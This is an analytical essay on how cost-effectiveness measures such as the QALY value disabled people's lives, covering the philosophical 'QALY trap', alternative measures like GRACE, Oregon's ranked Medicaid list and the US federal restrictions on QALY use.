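The panels that set the early disability weights for the DALY had to choose between giving blind people an equal claim to rescue and placing a high value on curing blindness. Users of the QALY face the same choice. In the earlier example, ten more years of life counted as 10 QALYs for a patient in full health and 6 for one with an impairment weighted at 0.6. Curing that impairment for ten years would add 4 QALYs. If an agency wants both life extensions to count as 10, it has to raise the weight to 1, and curing the impairment would then add 0 QALYs.

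Choosing a different weight doesn't help, because the value of ten years with the impairment and the value of curing it for ten years always add up to 10, so raising one lowers the other. In *Improving value measurement in cost-effectiveness analysis*, Ubel, Nord and colleagues (2000) complained that the method left out many people's wish to avoid discriminating against patients whose disability limits what treatment can do for them. They concluded that "the QALY model has us trapped", and philosophers now call the problem the QALY trap.

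### Double jeopardy

The best-known form of the disability objection is older and comes from Harris (1987). *QALYfying the value of life* imagines an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia, competing for treatment with someone who would have about five years of perfect health. Both want to live as long as they can. If the paraplegic patient's years add up to fewer QALYs, he loses priority for treatment because he has already lost the use of his legs, which Harris called "double jeopardy".

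Defenders of the QALY reply that most people would give up some of their remaining life for better health, so a year in poor health is worth less. Harris answered that a woman who would choose one healthy year over three painful ones has told her doctor which treatment to give her, but hasn't agreed to die so that a stranger can have the healthy year. He identifies the step that QALY users have to defend, from trade-offs within one life to trade-offs between people, even if he seems merely to restate the complaint.

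Harris would save as many lives as possible and spend only what is left on improving them, with exceptions for extreme pain and for rescues that add only hours or days. In *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, John, Millum and Wasserman (2016) object that he has no principled way to decide which conditions can outweigh saving a life. He also needs a way to count rescues, because a patient who needs seven procedures to live another 20 years doesn't gain more than a patient who needs only one.

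The trap doesn't depend on QALYs. Suppose three people need liver transplants. One is otherwise healthy, one is paraplegic and will stay so, and one is paraplegic but will walk again after treatment. Many people think saving the patient who stays paraplegic is as good as saving the otherwise healthy one. They also think saving a paraplegic patient and curing the paraplegia is better than saving the patient without curing it. It follows that saving and curing a paraplegic patient is better than saving the otherwise healthy one, although both end up in full health. John and colleagues know of no philosopher who accepts that conclusion.

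Frances Kamm avoids it by denying that such comparisons can be chained together. Her proposal has an odd result in an emergency room. Doctors are about to toss a coin between a healthy patient and a disabled one when a third patient arrives, whose life they could save and whose disability they could cure. They send the first disabled patient away and toss the coin between the other two, so that patient loses an even chance of survival because of a newcomer who may not be treated either.

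Other philosophers accept that saving the disabled patient does less good. Peter Singer and colleagues argued in 1995 that people who didn't know which patient they would be would choose a rule of saving whoever would gain more QALYs. John and colleagues reply that these people would be choosing between whole lives. Suppose both patients are 40 and would live to 80 if saved, and one has a lifelong disability that makes each year count as 0.55 QALYs. If the healthy patient is saved, that patient gets 80 QALYs over a lifetime and the disabled patient gets 22. If the disabled patient is saved, the healthy patient gets 40 and the disabled patient gets 44. Saving the healthy patient gives a higher average (51 against 42), but a cautious person could reasonably prefer a rule of saving the disabled patient, because the worse-off patient then gets 40 QALYs instead of 22.

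Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord's argument in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* is harder to answer. Alice and Beth are both 20 and will soon die of the same disease. Doctors can either give Alice 45 more years, blind, or give Beth 60 years blind or 35 years with her sight. Beth strongly prefers the 35. Giving Beth 60 blind years seems better than giving Alice 45, and giving Beth the 35 sighted years she prefers seems better still. The doctors would then be choosing 35 sighted years over 45 blind ones, which is wrong according to the disability objection.

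John and colleagues answer that it can be right to give a smaller benefit to someone who is worse off. That is true, but it doesn't apply to Alice and Beth, who start out equally badly off. John and colleagues' better reply is that Beth's preference gives the doctors a reason to choose her 35 years but doesn't give her a right to them. To escape the trap, they propose giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which some health agencies have tried through severity weights.

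### Who sets the quality weights?

In *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), the disability rights group DREDF criticizes the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses drug prices in the United States. The paper describes how QALY weights are usually set. A questionnaire called the EQ-5D asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or mental health. Members of the public then value each combination of answers, typically by a time trade-off, in which they compare a longer life in that state with a shorter one in full health. Someone who thinks ten years in a wheelchair would be as good as six years in full health gives the state a weight of 0.6.

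People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than the public does. Researchers call this gap the disability paradox, and Brazier (2005) reviews the debate over how to handle it in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*. The gap arises partly because people adapt by changing their goals and finding other ways to do things, which few expect beforehand. According to the review *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment*, people born with a disability adapt better than people who acquire one later. A healthy respondent who imagines waking up unable to walk may be judging the shock of the loss more than the life that follows.

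The two groups also mean different things by quality of life. The same review found that young wheelchair users talk about achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, none of which the standard questionnaires explicitly measure.

Menzel (2021) argues that the ratings should on balance come from people who have the condition, because they stand to lose treatment. The case for asking the public is that it pays for the care, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* notes that the public's answers may reflect bias or ignorance of what living with a disability is like. *Societal value, the person trade-off, and the dilemma of whose values* (Ubel, Richardson and Menzel, 2000) discusses a compromise that uses patients' answers to measure how a condition affects them and the public's answers to decide how much society values a change.

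Using patients' ratings would reduce the penalty on extending disabled people's lives. *Assessing the value of orphan drugs using conventional cost-effectiveness analysis* warns that it would also make cures look less valuable. Suppose patients rate life with the impairment at 0.85 instead of 0.6. At £30,000 per QALY, the most a health service would pay to keep one of them alive for ten years rises from £180,000 to £255,000. The most it would pay for a cure that lasts ten years falls from £120,000 to £45,000, even though a patient who has adapted well might still want the cure badly.

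Some disability scholars go further and hold that a disability is merely a difference, like race or sex, and doesn't make life worse overall. John and colleagues find this view much more plausible for deafness than for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles and causes early death. Even if the view were true of every disability, some illnesses would still clearly lower quality of life, and the trap would remain for those.

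In surveys, the public rates some health states as worse than being dead. *The QALY is ableist* points out that these states get negative weights. Ten more years at a weight of −0.1 count as a loss of 1 QALY, so an agency would record keeping the patient alive as a harm, even if the patient wanted to live.

### Do disabled patients lose out in practice?

Agencies rarely choose between two patients in the way Harris imagined. Nielsen (2025) explains in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* that they usually compare treatments for the same condition, use average quality weights, and offer an approved treatment to everyone who needs it. A paraplegic woman with breast cancer gets the same drug as other patients with the disease, and the agency does not multiply her years by a quality weight of 0.55.

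The weights can still matter when many of the people who need a treatment are disabled. Nielsen compares two treatments for ten people each. Each healthy patient gains 20 years, and each disabled patient gains 15 years at a quality weight of 0.8. Treating a group with one disabled patient yields 192 QALYs, and treating a group with five yields 160. Of the 32-QALY difference, 20 come from the disabled patients' shorter lives and 12 from the quality weight. If each treatment cost £5 million, the cost per QALY would be about £26,000 for the first group and £31,250 for the second. At a threshold of £30,000, the agency would reject the treatment for the group with more disabled people. Without the quality weight, that treatment would yield 175 QALYs at about £28,600 each, and the agency would accept it.

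In *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) constructed five scenarios with different effects on survival and quality of life, and found no systematic bias against disabled patients. They then collected 11 published analyses of chronic diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and kidney disease. In nine of them, the disabled subgroup gained more QALYs than the other patients, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that was better and cheaper than the alternative.

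Their result makes sense once the gain is split in two:

QALYs gained = extra years × new quality weight + years expected anyway × rise in the weight

A low quality weight reduces the value of extra years but leaves more room for improvement. In an example from John and colleagues, surgery yields 18 QALYs over 40 years if it prevents paraplegia and 8 if it repairs an unstable ankle. Disabled patients therefore tend to do well when a treatment improves their condition. Eleven analyses are a small sample, though, and some of the nine favourable results may reflect cheaper care rather than larger health gains for disabled patients.

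Two studies of Duchenne muscular dystrophy tested the case where any QALY bias against disabled people should be largest. In *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses for Patients* (2024), Klimchak, Sedita and colleagues modelled a drug that delays decline and death equally for 5-year-olds who can walk and 13-year-olds who can't. At a threshold of $150,000 per QALY, the drug's highest cost-effective price was 98 percent lower for the older boys. At $100,000 or less, treating them wasn't cost-effective even if the drug was free.

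Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, then separated the effects by modelling three imaginary drugs, each with a ten-year delay. These are the results for the 5-year-olds:

| Drug | QALYs gained | Change in care costs | Highest yearly price at $150,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays decline and death | 4.62 | +$81,317 | $30,384 |
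| Delays decline only | 3.38 | −$109,694 | $40,416 |
| Delays death only | 0.88 | +$218,901 | −$4,327 |

The drug that only delays death adds about 4.9 years after discounting, all in the last stage of the disease, which has a weight of 0.18. At $150,000 per QALY, each of those years is worth $27,000 but requires about $45,000 of care. The negative price results from both the low weight and the high care costs. With the same costs, the drug would be worth having at any weight above about 0.3. When the researchers left out the care costs, its value was positive.

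Their main claim, that a drug is worth less if it delays death as well as decline, is partly a result of quoting prices per year, because boys who live longer take the drug for longer. Over a lifetime, at $150,000 per QALY, the drug that delays both is worth almost the same as the drug that delays only decline, about $612,000 against $617,000. At $200,000 per QALY, the drug that delays both is worth more, $843,000 against $786,000, although its yearly price is still lower. At $100,000 or less, extending the boys' lives does reduce the drug's total value.

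The same five researchers wrote both papers. Three work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for Duchenne, and the other two have consulted for it. Sarepta designed and funded the 2026 analysis. The company didn't choose the quality weights and costs, which came from a model ICER had published, but it had an interest in showing that the usual method undervalues treatments like its own.

These results are consistent with what Ma and colleagues found, because they studied diseases in which treatment can often make disabled patients healthier, while the Duchenne papers modelled patients who would never regain the health they had lost. Using the QALY can help disabled people when they need a better arthritis drug, but disadvantage them when they need a drug that only prolongs life.

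### Would the public accept it?

*The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* (Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen, 2025) reports a July 2023 survey of 1,100 people in the UK about a hospital that gives cataract surgery to Adam but not to Bob. Bob needs it just as much, but he also has arthritis, which makes treating him less cost-effective. Respondents rated how wrong the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.8.

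Other groups read the same story with a reason added. The hospital stressed Bob's shorter life expectancy, his lower quality of life or his lower economic productivity, or it said that surgery would be less effective or more expensive for him. The averages stayed between 5.5 and 5.8, and none of the reasons made a significant difference. Nielsen argues elsewhere that it is easier to justify giving disabled people lower priority for their shorter lives than for their lower quality of life, and cites studies in which the public agrees. Here the averages were 5.55 for life expectancy and 5.74 for quality of life, which fits that view, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

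The story was almost bound to provoke disapproval because cataract surgery is cheap. Answers were so near the top of the scale that there was little room for one reason to be rated worse than another. The researchers also acknowledge that real agencies choose between treatments rather than between two named men. Respondents never learned what other patients would lose if the hospital treated Bob as well, so their answers don't show how much they would give up to treat him equally.

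### Three replacements

American law now restricts the use of QALYs in public programmes, which has revived interest in measures that count disabled people's extra years equally. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) compares three such measures.

The equal value of life years gained, which ICER uses, gives every extra year the same value. It adds any improvement in quality during the years the patient would have lived anyway:

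equal value = extra years + years expected anyway × rise in quality weight

Health years in total also counts improvements during the extra years:

health years = extra years + all years lived with treatment × rise in quality weight

Both measures revert to ordinary QALYs when a treatment doesn't extend life. Generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE) instead compares the quality of each extra year with the patient's usual quality of life before the illness, using a curve that reflects people's dislike of risks to their health.

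Lakdawalla and Doctor illustrate them with a treatment that raises the chance of surviving an illness from 10 percent to 100 percent. The illness cuts quality of life by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8 for most patients and from 0.5 to 0.4 for those who were already disabled. The value of one period of survival is:

| Measure | No prior disability | Prior disability |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 0.72 | 0.36 |
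| Equal value of life years gained | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Health years in total | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GRACE | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The QALY figure is the 90-point rise in survival multiplied by 0.8 or 0.4. The equal-value measure and health years in total leave out the quality weight, because the treatment doesn't change it. GRACE uses the ratio of quality after the illness to quality before it, which is 0.8 for both groups, and raises it to the power 0.7178 to allow for risk aversion.

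All three replacements treat the groups equally here, but the example includes no cure. The next table applies the published formulas to the impairment with a weight of 0.6. Each person rescued gains ten years of life and would otherwise die immediately.

| Treatment | QALYs | Equal value | Health years | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue a healthy person | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rescue a disabled person, who stays disabled | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
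| Rescue a disabled person and cure the disability | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Cure a disabled person who would live ten years anyway | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |

Under the equal-value measure, a cure is worth 4 on its own but nothing when the same treatment also saves the patient's life. A health service would therefore pay more for two drugs, one that saves the patient and one that cures the disability, than for a single drug that does both. John and colleagues made this objection to an earlier proposal by Ubel and colleagues to treat rescue and cure as separate decisions. The measure also ranks ten extra years with the impairment above nine in full health, even if every patient would choose the nine.

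Health years in total and GRACE avoid those results by counting the rescue and cure of a disabled person for about 40 percent more than the rescue of a healthy one, though both would otherwise die and both end up healthy. John and colleagues thought no philosopher would defend this conclusion. A hospital with one dose would have to turn away the healthy patient because she had never been disabled, although someone could argue that treating the disabled patient does two good things instead of one.

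Rankings by the equal-value measure and by health years in total can also reverse when standard care improves. In an example from Lakdawalla and Doctor, an old treatment keeps 10 percent of patients alive over three periods. Two new treatments are available. The first keeps 90 percent alive, and the second keeps 99 percent alive but leaves them in much worse health in the middle period. Compared with the old treatment, the second has the larger equal-value gain, at 2.84 against 2.61. Once the first becomes standard care, however, the second scores −0.09 relative to it, so the agency should reject the second. The ranking by health years in total reverses in the same way. The QALY ranking stays the same, because each treatment has one QALY total that doesn't depend on what it replaces.

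Lakdawalla and Doctor also found cases in which a drug looks worse than an old treatment but better than an improved version of it. These cases depend on differences of a few thousandths of a year and seem unlikely to affect many decisions. The reversal is more worrying, because standard care changes all the time.

Counting extra years equally doesn't remove the cost of caring for people during them, either. ICER's version counts every extra year as 0.851, the average weight in the general population. When Sedita and colleagues applied it, the drug that only delays death became worth up to $20,041 a year at $150,000 per QALY. At $50,000 per QALY, the drug still wasn't cost-effective even if it was free.

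GRACE is more consistent over time, but it treats disabled people equally only if the curve has a particular shape (economists call it constant relative risk aversion) and disability reduces quality of life by the same proportion before and after the illness. If disability instead subtracts 0.2 in both periods, so that quality falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the treatment is worth about 0.73 to disabled patients and 0.77 to the others.

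In the GRACE model, disability makes an extra year of life less valuable, as it does with QALYs. But it also makes money less useful to the patient, who will therefore give up more of it to stay alive. Under the two conditions these effects cancel exactly, which is why the values match. The people the measure is meant to protect may not like that reason. Lakdawalla, who helped to develop GRACE, and Doctor acknowledge that real preferences may not meet the conditions. They suggest that an agency could reasonably assume them anyway for the sake of fairness, as analysts already do when they ignore differences in income. The agency would then be treating disabled patients equally by choice, whatever their preferences turned out to be.

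## Why has the United States barred the QALY from public programmes?

American officials first made the legal case against the QALY in a dispute with Oregon. In 1990 the state tried to rank nearly every medical treatment by its cost per QALY, but dropped the method because the results were so odd. Two years later the federal government rejected the state's replacement list, saying that the list discriminated against disabled people. Congress and the health department have since adopted bans based on much the same reasoning.

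### Tooth caps and appendectomies

The ranking grew out of a cut to Medicaid, the federal and state programme that pays for poor people's health care. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants. *The “Oregon Plan” and the ADA* (Roggin, 1994) puts their cost at $1.1 million for an average of 11 people a year, and the legislature spent the money on prenatal care for more than 1,500 women. That December a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died of leukaemia after a campaign had raised $80,000 of the $100,000 he needed for a bone marrow transplant. He was a poor candidate for the operation because his cancer was not in remission, but the case shocked the state.

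John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor, was then president of the state senate. According to *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997), he thought a state short of money should cut the least useful treatments before it cut people from the programme or paid doctors less. A law he steered through in 1989 opened Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line, only 57 percent of whom had been eligible. To pay for this, an independent commission would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to fund but could not change the ranking.

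The commission's first ranking, in May 1990, used this formula:

score = cost of treatment ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

The net benefit is the average rise in patients' quality weight, with death counted as 0. The score is therefore a cost per QALY, and a low score meant a high place on the list. Figures that the physician David Hadorn published in 1991 show how the formula treated two very different operations:

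| | Tooth cap | Appendectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $38.10 | $5,744 |
| Net benefit | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Years the benefit lasts | 4 | 48 |
| QALYs per patient | 0.32 | 46.6 |
| Cost per QALY | $119 | $123 |

An appendectomy gives a patient about 145 times as many QALYs as a tooth cap but costs about 151 times as much. The two therefore ended up close together on the list, with the tooth cap very slightly ahead, even though untreated appendicitis can kill and going without the tooth cap does not (Baron and Ubel, 2001, *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*).

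DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the list, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the ranking conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. Cheap, effective treatments for trivial problems, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. They concluded that such a formula can measure the cost of fixing a condition but not the importance of fixing it. That isn't quite right, because the difference between 0.97 and 0.08 measures importance to the patient. The commissioners disliked that enough small benefits could outweigh a large one, which is true of any ranking by cost per QALY.

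### Was it the formula or the data?

The data were certainly bad. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment evaluated the plan in a 1992 report, which is reproduced in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024). One of the report's examples is surgery for chronic ear infections. Oregon's doctors had estimated that 15 percent of patients would be dead within five years without the surgery and 1 percent with it. That difference is very hard to believe, and it accounts for about half of the calculated benefit. The formula then assumed that the benefit would last for 69 years. This gave 16.6 QALYs for $1,500, or about $90 per QALY, which is a better score than the appendectomy's.

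The quality weights were no better. They came from a telephone survey in which 1,001 Oregonians rated health problems from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). Being overweight or having acne took 0.215 off a person's quality weight, while losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or a coma took off only 0.114. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), respondents rated blackouts only as part of a "worst" state that combined several problems, so the weight is probably what remained after the other problems had been subtracted. Wearing glasses took off 0.055, which makes 18 years in glasses about as bad as losing a year of life. The survey also implied that taking prescribed medicine or following a diet took off 0.123, but the commissioners had already set this to zero because they didn't consider it a serious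 problem.

Baron and Ubel suspect that surveys like this one generally exaggerate the severity of minor conditions. In an earlier study, people who imagined a pea-sized cyst on the hand that ached once a month rated it 92 out of 100 on average. Taken literally, that rating implies that curing about 12 such cysts would do as much good as saving a life.

Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. For the 1990 list, which was supposed to follow cost-effectiveness, the correlation was −0.08, or essentially no relationship. For the 1991 list, which the commissioners made after giving up on the formula, it was +0.39. Oregon never had a ranking by cost-effectiveness, although critics often cite it as proof that people won't accept one.

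Still, better data might not have saved the list. Hadorn blamed the rule of rescue, the strong feeling that a person whose life is in danger comes first, whatever the cost. Baron and Ubel tested another explanation, that people weigh cost and benefit when they rate treatments one at a time but look mainly at the benefit when they see a finished list. Seventy people on the internet rated 16 treatments, taking account of the cost, and then saw a ranking based on their own ratings. Of the 47 who wanted to change something, most tended to move up the expensive treatments and those with large benefits, even though the costs were printed on the list. The effect was small, with average correlations of about 0.1, but bad data from doctors can't explain it, because the ranking came entirely from the participants' own answers.

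### Categories first, then changes by hand

For the second list, the commissioners sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Treatments that make little or no difference to quality of life came last. The commissioners ranked the pairs within each category by net benefit, ignoring cost. Then they went through the list line by line and moved pairs that still looked misplaced, sometimes because of their cost.

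Under this system a tooth cap could not rank above an appendectomy, because it was in a lower category. The commissioners had in effect ruled that no number of minor benefits could outweigh saving a life.

They based the order of the categories partly on 12 public hearings and 47 community meetings. About 1,000 people came to the meetings, but two thirds of them worked in health care, two thirds had finished college, and only 5 percent were on Medicaid. In 1991 the legislature funded the first 587 lines, although the commission had recommended funding the first 640. The unfunded lines included breast reconstruction after a mastectomy and treatment for the last stage of AIDS.

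### The federal refusal

Oregon needed a waiver of the federal Medicaid rules before it could start. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the health secretary under President George H. W. Bush, refused the waiver under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had applied to state governments for only a few months. His department found "considerable evidence" that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's.

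The department objected mainly to the telephone survey, saying that people without a disability systematically underrate life with one. The commission's own report had noted that respondents who had lived with a problem thought it less severe than those who hadn't. Oregon's lawyers did not deny that the list reflected this bias but argued that its effect was limited. The department replied, using Oregon's own figures, that replacing every survey weight with 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

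The department also objected to two lines. Oregon would pay for a liver transplant for most people with cirrhosis (line 366) but not for people whose cirrhosis came from alcohol (line 690), and the department saw no medical reason for the difference. It regarded alcoholism as a disability and suggested that Oregon copy Medicare, which covered transplants for these patients if they had enough support to stay sober. The other line denied life support to extremely premature babies.

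These objections are reasonable, but another went much further. The commissioners had used "quality of life" and "ability to function" as values when they ranked the categories and moved items by hand. The department said these values favour people without disabilities and told Oregon to redo the rankings without them. But a state that is not allowed to value the ability to function has trouble explaining why it pays for hip replacements. The department had again met the QALY trap, and it escaped by no longer counting the benefit of curing a disability.

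Many people doubted that disability was the real reason for rejecting Oregon's plan. Bodenheimer calls the grounds "somewhat questionable" and reports that some Oregonians thought Bush feared being called the "rationing president" in an election year. The Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care* lists opponents including Senator Al Gore; the Children's Defense Fund, which objected to experimenting on the poor; and the National Right to Life Committee, which objected to any calculation of quality of life. Sullivan, in a letter to the New York Times, said that disability organisations had written to him with strong objections and that Oregon would certainly have been sued if he had approved the plan.

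### The same list by another method

Oregon discarded the survey and started again. Bodenheimer describes a version that ranked treatments by the chance of death or disability with and without treatment. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the federal lawyers would eventually accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. On 19 March 1993, the Clinton administration announced its approval of a list of 688 treatments, of which the first 568 would be covered.

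About 85 percent of the items were in almost the same place as before. This roughly fits Oregon's earlier analysis of the survey weights, in which about a sixth of the services moved by 30 places or more. It also fits DiPrete and Coffman's account of the method, in which the commissioners, with most measures of health outcomes forbidden, relied more on their own judgement and so put back many of the values that the public had expressed in the meetings and the survey. The government had removed the biased numbers from the calculation, but the commissioners had already read them. Oregon had been able to show how much the survey mattered by rerunning the 1991 ranking with different weights, but nobody could test the effect of the commissioners' judgement in this way.

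The plan started on 1 February 1994, and the controversy mostly subsided. Within three years, the plan added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid. Most treatments below the line did little good, and the state always paid for the diagnostic visit. Some doctors chose a diagnosis above the line for patients whose real illness was below it. Private health plans covered 87 percent of patients, for a fixed sum per patient from the state, and could pay for treatments below the line at their own expense. One plan approved a $75,000 bone marrow transplant, an unproven treatment below the line, for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour.

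A formula returned in 2006, when the commission rebuilt the list:

score = category weight × (healthy life years + suffering + effects on other people + vulnerability + complications prevented) × effectiveness × need for treatment

The commissioners scored most of these factors from 0 to 5 and used cost only to break ties. Maternity care had a category weight of 100 and treatment of fatal diseases a weight of 40, so a treatment for a fatal disease needed two and a half times as many points to get the same score. Conditions that affect groups such as people with HIV received points for vulnerability, which worked against the bias that the department had found in 1992. The new order looked very different, but almost the same services stayed below the line.

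### The end of the funding line

The list was supposed to let the state save money in a recession by raising the line, but the federal government rarely allowed it. In 1997 the legislature tried to move the line from 581 to 574, and federal officials approved a move only to 578. DiPrete and Coffman complain that Oregon therefore had to restrict eligibility and cut payments to doctors, which Kitzhaber had wanted to avoid. A fact sheet from the Oregon Health Authority explains that from 2012 the federal Medicaid agency refused any move that would reduce benefits. The line has not moved since.

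The funding line will disappear on 1 January 2027, when federal permission for it ends. The Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) says that the state funds 470 of the list's 641 lines this year. From January the state will have to pay for any medically necessary treatment in the categories that its Medicaid plan covers, and it will use the ranked list only as a guide to what counts as medically necessary. Patients will gain treatment for conditions such as tension headaches and fibromyalgia, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*, and the state expects its payments to health plans to rise by only 0.7 percent.

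So the state was saving very little from the line by the end. Bodenheimer put the share of spending below it at about 10 percent in the 1990s. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the state will still refuse some of what is now below the line.

Oregon's list is ending because the federal agency is withdrawing a waiver of its ordinary rules on how much care Medicaid must cover, not because of disability law. In *Prioritized List of Health Services Moves from Waiver to State Plan Authority* (2022), the state presented the change as a success, saying the process was so well established that it no longer needed testing. The health plans were less positive. *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025), from COHO, an association that represents them, quotes a medical director who credits the list with helping to insure 97 percent of Oregonians. The list may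 have helped politically, but Tennessee added 400,000 people to Medicaid in the 1990s without one. A bill to rewrite Oregon's law stalled in February, as The Lund Report's *Rewrite of state's health care rationing law stalls in Salem* (2026) recounts, and the health authority went ahead through its own rules.

The QALY was still an issue in Oregon long after 1992. In 2024 Terdal, a volunteer advocate, filed the old federal letters to support a state bill banning QALYs from the ranking. Terdal has also done paid research for the National Council on Disability, a federal agency.

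### What the federal bans cover

No federal law bans the QALY outright. The restrictions differ in whom they bind and in what they forbid:

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1182, added by the Affordable Care Act (2010) | A federally funded research institute, and the health secretary when running Medicare | Using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure, as a threshold |
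| Inflation Reduction Act (2022) | The health secretary when negotiating Medicare drug prices | Using research in a way that values extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life less than another person's |
| Rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act (2024) | Anyone who receives money from the health department, including state Medicaid programmes and most hospitals | Using a measure that discounts extra life because of disability to deny or limit care |
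| Bill passed by the House in February 2024 | All federal health programmes, and state programmes with federal money | Using QALYs or similar measures to decide on coverage or payment |

Medicare insures people over 65 and some younger disabled people. The 2010 law stops it from using a QALY threshold to decide what to cover, what to pay or which incentives to offer. The ban also covers any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". The law doesn't stop researchers from publishing QALYs or private insurers from using them, and it didn't cover state Medicaid programmes. The 2024 rule extended the principle to the states, though it doesn't mention the QALY by name and applies only where the discount leads to worse access to care. A measure that counts every extra year equally, such as the equal value of life years gained, seems to be allowed.

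The clause on drug prices repeats wording from the 2010 law. It covers age and terminal illness as well as disability, so, like Congress's 2004 ban on age-based values, it may rule out any measure that counts years of life. The health economists Peter Neumann and Milton Weinstein objected in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2010 that the original wording, read literally, would forbid officials to value an extra month for a 100-year-old in a vegetative state any differently from many healthy years for a child.

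The House bill would have gone furthest, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. It had passed the House by only 211 votes to 208, with almost all of its support from Republicans. Its supporters reintroduced it in June 2025.

### How Medicare decides without it

Medicare had no QALY threshold even before the ban. The law requires it to pay for care that is "reasonable and necessary", and officials have long interpreted this as excluding cost from decisions about whether to cover a treatment. For most drugs that doctors administer, Medicare pays the average sales price plus a percentage.

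The negotiated prices, which first took effect in January 2026, come closest to a judgement of value. The law caps the price at a share of what other American buyers pay on average, which falls from 75 percent to 40 percent the longer a drug has been on the market. Officials start with the price of alternative treatments, adjust it for how much better or worse the drug works, and then consider factors such as the company's research costs and whether it has recovered them. They may use the clinical findings of a study that reports QALYs if they set the QALY results aside.

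This procedure doesn't put a dollar value on a given improvement in health, but officials still have to decide, just as the EPA does when it leaves the value of cleaner air blank. If Medicare agrees to pay $20,000 more for a drug than for its alternative, and patients live a month longer on it, Medicare is paying $240,000 per additional year of life.

### Advocates, economists and drug companies

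Disability advocates want the bans because they don't trust officials to use QALYs carefully. In a 2019 report, the National Council on Disability urged Congress to keep QALYs out of Medicare and Medicaid. Oregon's experience gives advocates good reason for their distrust. The state asked the general public to rate disabilities and used the answers, which its own commission knew were biased, until the federal government stopped it. People on Medicaid also can't easily go elsewhere if the programme refuses them a treatment. And when a programme saves money by refusing a drug that extends disabled people's lives, the savings may not go to other disabled people.

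Defenders of cost-effectiveness analysis answer that every programme has limits and that a ban only makes them harder to see. Before Oregon drew up its ranked list, it held down spending by leaving out 43 percent of its poorest residents, many of whom were presumably disabled or ill, and this exclusion provoked much less outrage than the ranking did. Defenders also point out that the survey's bias came from the weights, which a government could correct by asking patients or by counting extra years of life equally. A vague ban on "similar measures" may also deter officials from making those corrections.

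The bans prevent one wrong, refusing to extend someone's life because of a low quality weight, and the advocates are right that this needed a rule. The case for going further, as the House bill would, is weaker, because officials in more programmes would then make the same trade-offs without a stated basis, as Oregon's commissioners did in 1993.

Drug companies have an interest in barring the QALY, because a buyer with a cost-effectiveness threshold can refuse to pay more than a certain price. But when the Oregon plan was new, the Pink Sheet reported that a state legislator named Kotulski had told the industry it was a chance to prove that drugs were as cost-effective as the companies had been saying for years. Later the industry's main trade group, PhRMA, joined the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, a coalition that campaigns against the QALY alongside disability and patient groups. The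 coalition's chairman, Tony Coelho, has epilepsy and sponsored the Americans with Disabilities Act when he was in Congress. His objection to the QALY doesn't depend on the industry's money, though that money helps it reach more people.

### Would foreign prices bring the QALY back?

In December 2025 the agency that runs Medicare proposed two trials of "most favoured nation" pricing, one for drugs that doctors administer and one for drugs from pharmacies. Companies would owe Medicare a rebate if they charged it more than a benchmark based on prices in 19 other rich countries. Critics, including drug companies and some disability groups, say this would bring the QALY into Medicare's pricing, because several of those countries use it when they decide what to pay.

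Suppose a drug gives patients two more years of life with a condition that has a quality weight of 0.5, which amounts to 1 QALY. At the top of its normal range, NICE would accept an extra cost of £35,000, but if it counted the two years in full, it would accept £70,000. If the British price then set the benchmark, Medicare would pay less for the drug partly because of a quality weight that it is not allowed to use itself.

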